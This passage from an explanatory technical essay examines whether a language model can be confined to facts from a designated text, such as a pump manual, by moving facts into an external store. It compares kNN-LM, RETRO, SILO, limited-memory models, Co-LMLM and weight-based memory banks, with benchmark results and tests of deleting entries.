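Later work points to the make-up of the tuning data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three common collections and found that few of their examples depend on text from the user. It also found that tuned models lose some of their ability to use supplied text when a prompt contains the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. This is apparently because the models have learned to give the user's turn less weight. To counter this, the paper adds a special token to the training examples that do depend on supplied text. The model then gives more weight to the user's text whenever a prompt contains that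 token. An operator can use this method only if the model's developer included the token in training.

Instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to cause this decline. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared models tuned on examples with supplied text to models tuned on examples without it. The models tuned with supplied text gave answers that were better grounded. They also stored less knowledge in their weights during tuning and relied less on what was already there, but such tuning doesn't remove what a broad model learned in pretraining.

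## Keeping facts in a store outside the model

Making a broad model follow a manual is hard partly because its weights already contain competing facts. Some researchers have tried to keep facts out of the weights by training a model that learns language from broad text but looks facts up in a separate store. An operator could then replace that store with one built only from the designated texts. For the pump, the new store would contain the 6 bar limit but not the boiling point of water. This works only if training can separate facts from the competence needed to use them.

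### Earlier stores

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM. Its store has an entry for every position in a text collection, which pairs the model's internal representation of the text up to that point with the token that came next. At each step, the program finds the entries closest to the current text and blends their tokens with the model's own prediction:

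probability = *λ* × probability from the store + (1 − *λ*) × the model's own probability

An external store helps most with rare patterns such as facts, and an operator can swap it without retraining the model. But the model has had ordinary pretraining, so its weights still contain everything it learned there.

RETRO, a later system, searches a store of trillions of tokens for passages similar to the text it is processing and reads them through extra attention layers. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reports that with retrieval switched off, RETRO still performs about as well as ordinary models, so its weights must contain much of what those models learn.

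*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on permissively licensed text. The model retrieves other text, such as copyrighted books, from a separate store only when answering, using the kNN-LM method. A publisher can withdraw a work by having it deleted from the store. Without the store, the model does badly on subjects its training text doesn't cover. Its weights still contain any fact that appears in the permissively licensed text, presumably including the boiling point of water.

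### How a limited-memory model learns one sentence

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) changed pretraining so that the model learns to look facts up instead of memorising them. Their aim is close to the pump manufacturer's. They want, for example, a restaurant chain's assistant that can't answer questions about history or prescription medicine.

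A fact here consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. GPT-4o marked facts in a small set of passages, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The marked facts also became the store's 54.6 million entries.

One training sentence is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Marking turns it into a longer sequence with four parts:

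| Text | Purpose | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original text | Yes |
| Napoleon, Birth Date | Query to the store | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Value from the store | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original text | Yes |

Special markers separate the parts. The training loss is

loss = −(*m*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *m*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, and *m* is 0 for the value from the store and the marker that closes it, and 1 for everything else. The model therefore gains nothing from predicting the date in the third part. The date in the fourth part does count, but the model can copy it from the third.

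When the model later writes about Napoleon, it produces the query itself. The program compares the query with the entries by cosine similarity, the measure used to search for passages, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". The program then inserts the value of the closest entry, or the word "unknown" if no entry reaches a similarity of 0.6.

### Accuracy with and without the store

Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 124 million to 382 million parameters. Each had a counterpart of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. The table shows the results for the largest size. The biography test measures the share of a model's statements that are true, T-REx tests whether the model can complete a factual sentence, and the PopQA questions are about obscure subjects.

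| Model | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited-memory model, store on | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Limited-memory model, store off | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With the store, the small model comes close to a model 18 times its size on the first two tests and clearly beats it on the third. The more important comparison for confinement is between the model with its store off and its twin, which scores 13.5 points higher on T-REx. This is good evidence that the model's weights contain fewer facts than its twin's. The 38.5% it still scores must come from facts that got into the weights anyway and from guesses. For example, on one item the model has to name the profession of an Indian man born in 1968, and "actor" is a reasonable guess.

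The biography scores don't show the same reduction. The two smallest models did better with the store off than their twins did, scoring 14.9% against 10.7% and 11.3% against 10.1%. A model can score well on this test by making vague statements, so the test is a poor measure of what the weights contain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

A lookup also doesn't guarantee that the next words come from the store. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), includes sample biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura. In one, the largest model looked up the year he joined his club. The store returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model wrote "2013". The 176-million-parameter model gave a different date, July 2015. A program could flag such cases by comparing each returned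 value with the words that follow it.

Moving facts to the store didn't measurably harm language ability. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the largest model averaged 37.8% and its twin 37.7%. However, guessing would average 30.7%, so neither model showed much ability that the move could have harmed.

### Deleting an entry

To remove a fact, an operator deletes its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They deleted the entries behind 5% of the questions and compared the resulting model with one that had never trained on that 5%. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two. Its *p*-value was 0.70 for the 382-million-parameter model, and anything above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. NPO, a method that removes knowledge by further training, also passed, with a *p*-value of 0.14,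 but unlike deletion, it lowered a combined score for the model's other abilities, from 0.60 to 0.45.

Deleting a fact is easier for invented authors than for real people, because nothing about invented authors appears in the rest of the training text. The Wikipedia store uses 8.5 million different relations, so Napoleon's birth date might also appear under "Born" or "Date of Birth", and deleting one entry would leave the others. The model could also have learned the date in its weights from a sentence that the marking program missed.

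Deletion doesn't teach a model to abstain either. Zhao and colleagues' models weren't trained in what to write after the store returns "unknown". In the T-REx test, when the program finds no match, it lets the model answer from its weights instead of returning "unknown".

### A larger store of text

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. When one of its models needs a fact, it produces a marker instead of writing out a query, and the program searches the store using the model's internal representation at that marker. Each entry is still readable text with a link to its source document, so an operator can inspect or delete it.

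Their largest store has 2.2 billion entries, but the model that uses it has only 360 million parameters. The results below use a smaller store of 240 million entries from Wikipedia. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Co-LMLM, store on | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
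| Co-LMLM, store off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |

With the store off, Co-LMLM answers half as many TriviaQA questions as its twin. On the five tests of language ability, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its twin 55.0%. Both models score well above chance, so the evidence on language ability is also stronger than in the earlier work.

Most of the model's mistakes come from the search. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the program retrieved the wrong entry. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, for example, it retrieved facts about a photographic magazine. In another 12, the model never looked up the fact it needed, and in the remaining one it retrieved the right answer but didn't use it.

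The biggest problem for a confined assistant is that, by design, the model answers from its weights when no entry in the store is similar enough, so that it can still give facts the store lacks. An operator who wants the model to abstain would have to turn off this fallback and train the model to decline.

### Stores made of weights

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) put rare facts in a bank of extra weights instead of readable text. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and kept splitting until they had 65,536 topics. Each topic has its own block of weights, which changes only when the model trains on text about that topic, so training on other subjects is less likely to overwrite a rare fact. To answer a question, the program picks the closest topics and adds their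 blocks to a small "anchor" model.

An anchor with 160 million parameters used 18 million weights at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion. It scored 40.3% on tests of specific knowledge, compared with 35.7% when it used one general-purpose block of the same size for every question. On tests of common knowledge, the difference was less than 1 point. Pouransari and colleagues intended this because they want common knowledge to stay in the anchor.

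Blocking part of the bank removes some knowledge. A 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements fell from 70% to 20% when the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank. But nobody can read or correct individual facts in a block. To limit the bank to a pump manual, a developer would have to train a new block on the manual, with the same difficulties as any other training on a short text. The anchor can also contain facts. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the existing models that Pouransari and colleagues added a bank to, got 96.6% of the atomic numbers right without it.

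Other memory designs from 2026 also use weights. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) calls its memory "parametric". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, which lets a model look up fixed patterns instead of computing them. Feldman and colleagues list Engram among designs whose memory people can't directly inspect or edit. These designs may make models more efficient, but they don't give an operator a list of permitted facts.

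### Facts that stay in the weights by design

A store can control only the facts that somebody decided to mark. Feldman and colleagues' instructions to Gemini, which marked the first examples, exclude several kinds of knowledge:

- Dictionary definitions, such as what a multi-tool is.
- Anything that follows from common sense or from a person's job, such as a firefighter putting out a fire.
- Facts that any educated adult knows. One of the examples is that water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

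The pump's manufacturer needs the opposite of the last rule. A model trained under that rule is supposed to keep the boiling point in its weights, so replacing the store with the manual would not remove that fact from the model.

A developer could write a stricter rule, but the marking would still be imperfect. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the program that marked the full collection missed 19 of the 723 facts it should have found. If it did equally well on web pages, it would leave roughly 50 million statements of fact unmarked for the largest store. Common facts are the hardest to keep out of the model, because each appears in so many sentences that the program is likely to miss some.

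Zhao and colleagues found that factual accuracy kept rising as they moved more facts to the store, while language scores held steady. They started with the facts that an ordinary model had most trouble learning and gradually added easier ones. The method covers only knowledge that fits the form of entity, relation and value, and they describe extending it to other kinds of knowledge as an open problem.

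Reasoning may be easier to separate from factual coverage than word meanings are. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results on mathematics tests for a model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, only some of them from knowledge-oriented sources. The model has no external store, yet it learned enough facts to do reasonably well on MMLU, so the separation is only partial.

### The conversion question again

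The factor for converting bar to kilopascals and the boiling point of water both fit Zhao and colleagues' form well: (bar, value in kilopascals) → 100 and (water, boiling point) → 100 °C. The form is therefore no basis for allowing one and excluding the other.

Feldman and colleagues' rules could place the conversion factor in either the model or the store. The factor is part of the definition of an ordinary word, and they leave such definitions unmarked, but it is also a number that people search for, and they mark those. If the factor goes into the store, replacing the store's contents with the manual's facts removes it, and the model can no longer answer in kilopascals.

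The operator can solve this by adding a table of approved conversions to the store. This has an advantage over an instruction to use "only the manual and basic knowledge", because anyone can read the table and see what the model may look up.

The table isn't enough by itself. The model must have learned that bars and kilopascals both measure pressure, or it will have no basis for looking up a conversion. It must then multiply 6 by 100, and no store can list every possible product. Similarly, to conclude that a valve that closes anticlockwise opens clockwise, it needs the general rule that opening reverses closing.

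A store can contain methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a collection of problem-solving procedures taken from earlier solutions. Retrieving them improved several models' results in mathematics, science and coding. But those models could already reason well. LittleLearner got no benefit from worked examples of methods it hadn't learned, so a model probably needs some competence in its weights before it can use a stored procedure.

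Zhao, Feldman and their colleagues tested stores with millions of entries, so it is hard to predict how such a model would behave with a store the size of a manual. One could test this directly by giving the model a store with only the pump's facts and the conversion table, then asking the technician's four questions. The maximum pressure and the direction of the valve should be the easiest, since each needs one lookup. The boiling point is the answer most likely to leak in from the model's training.
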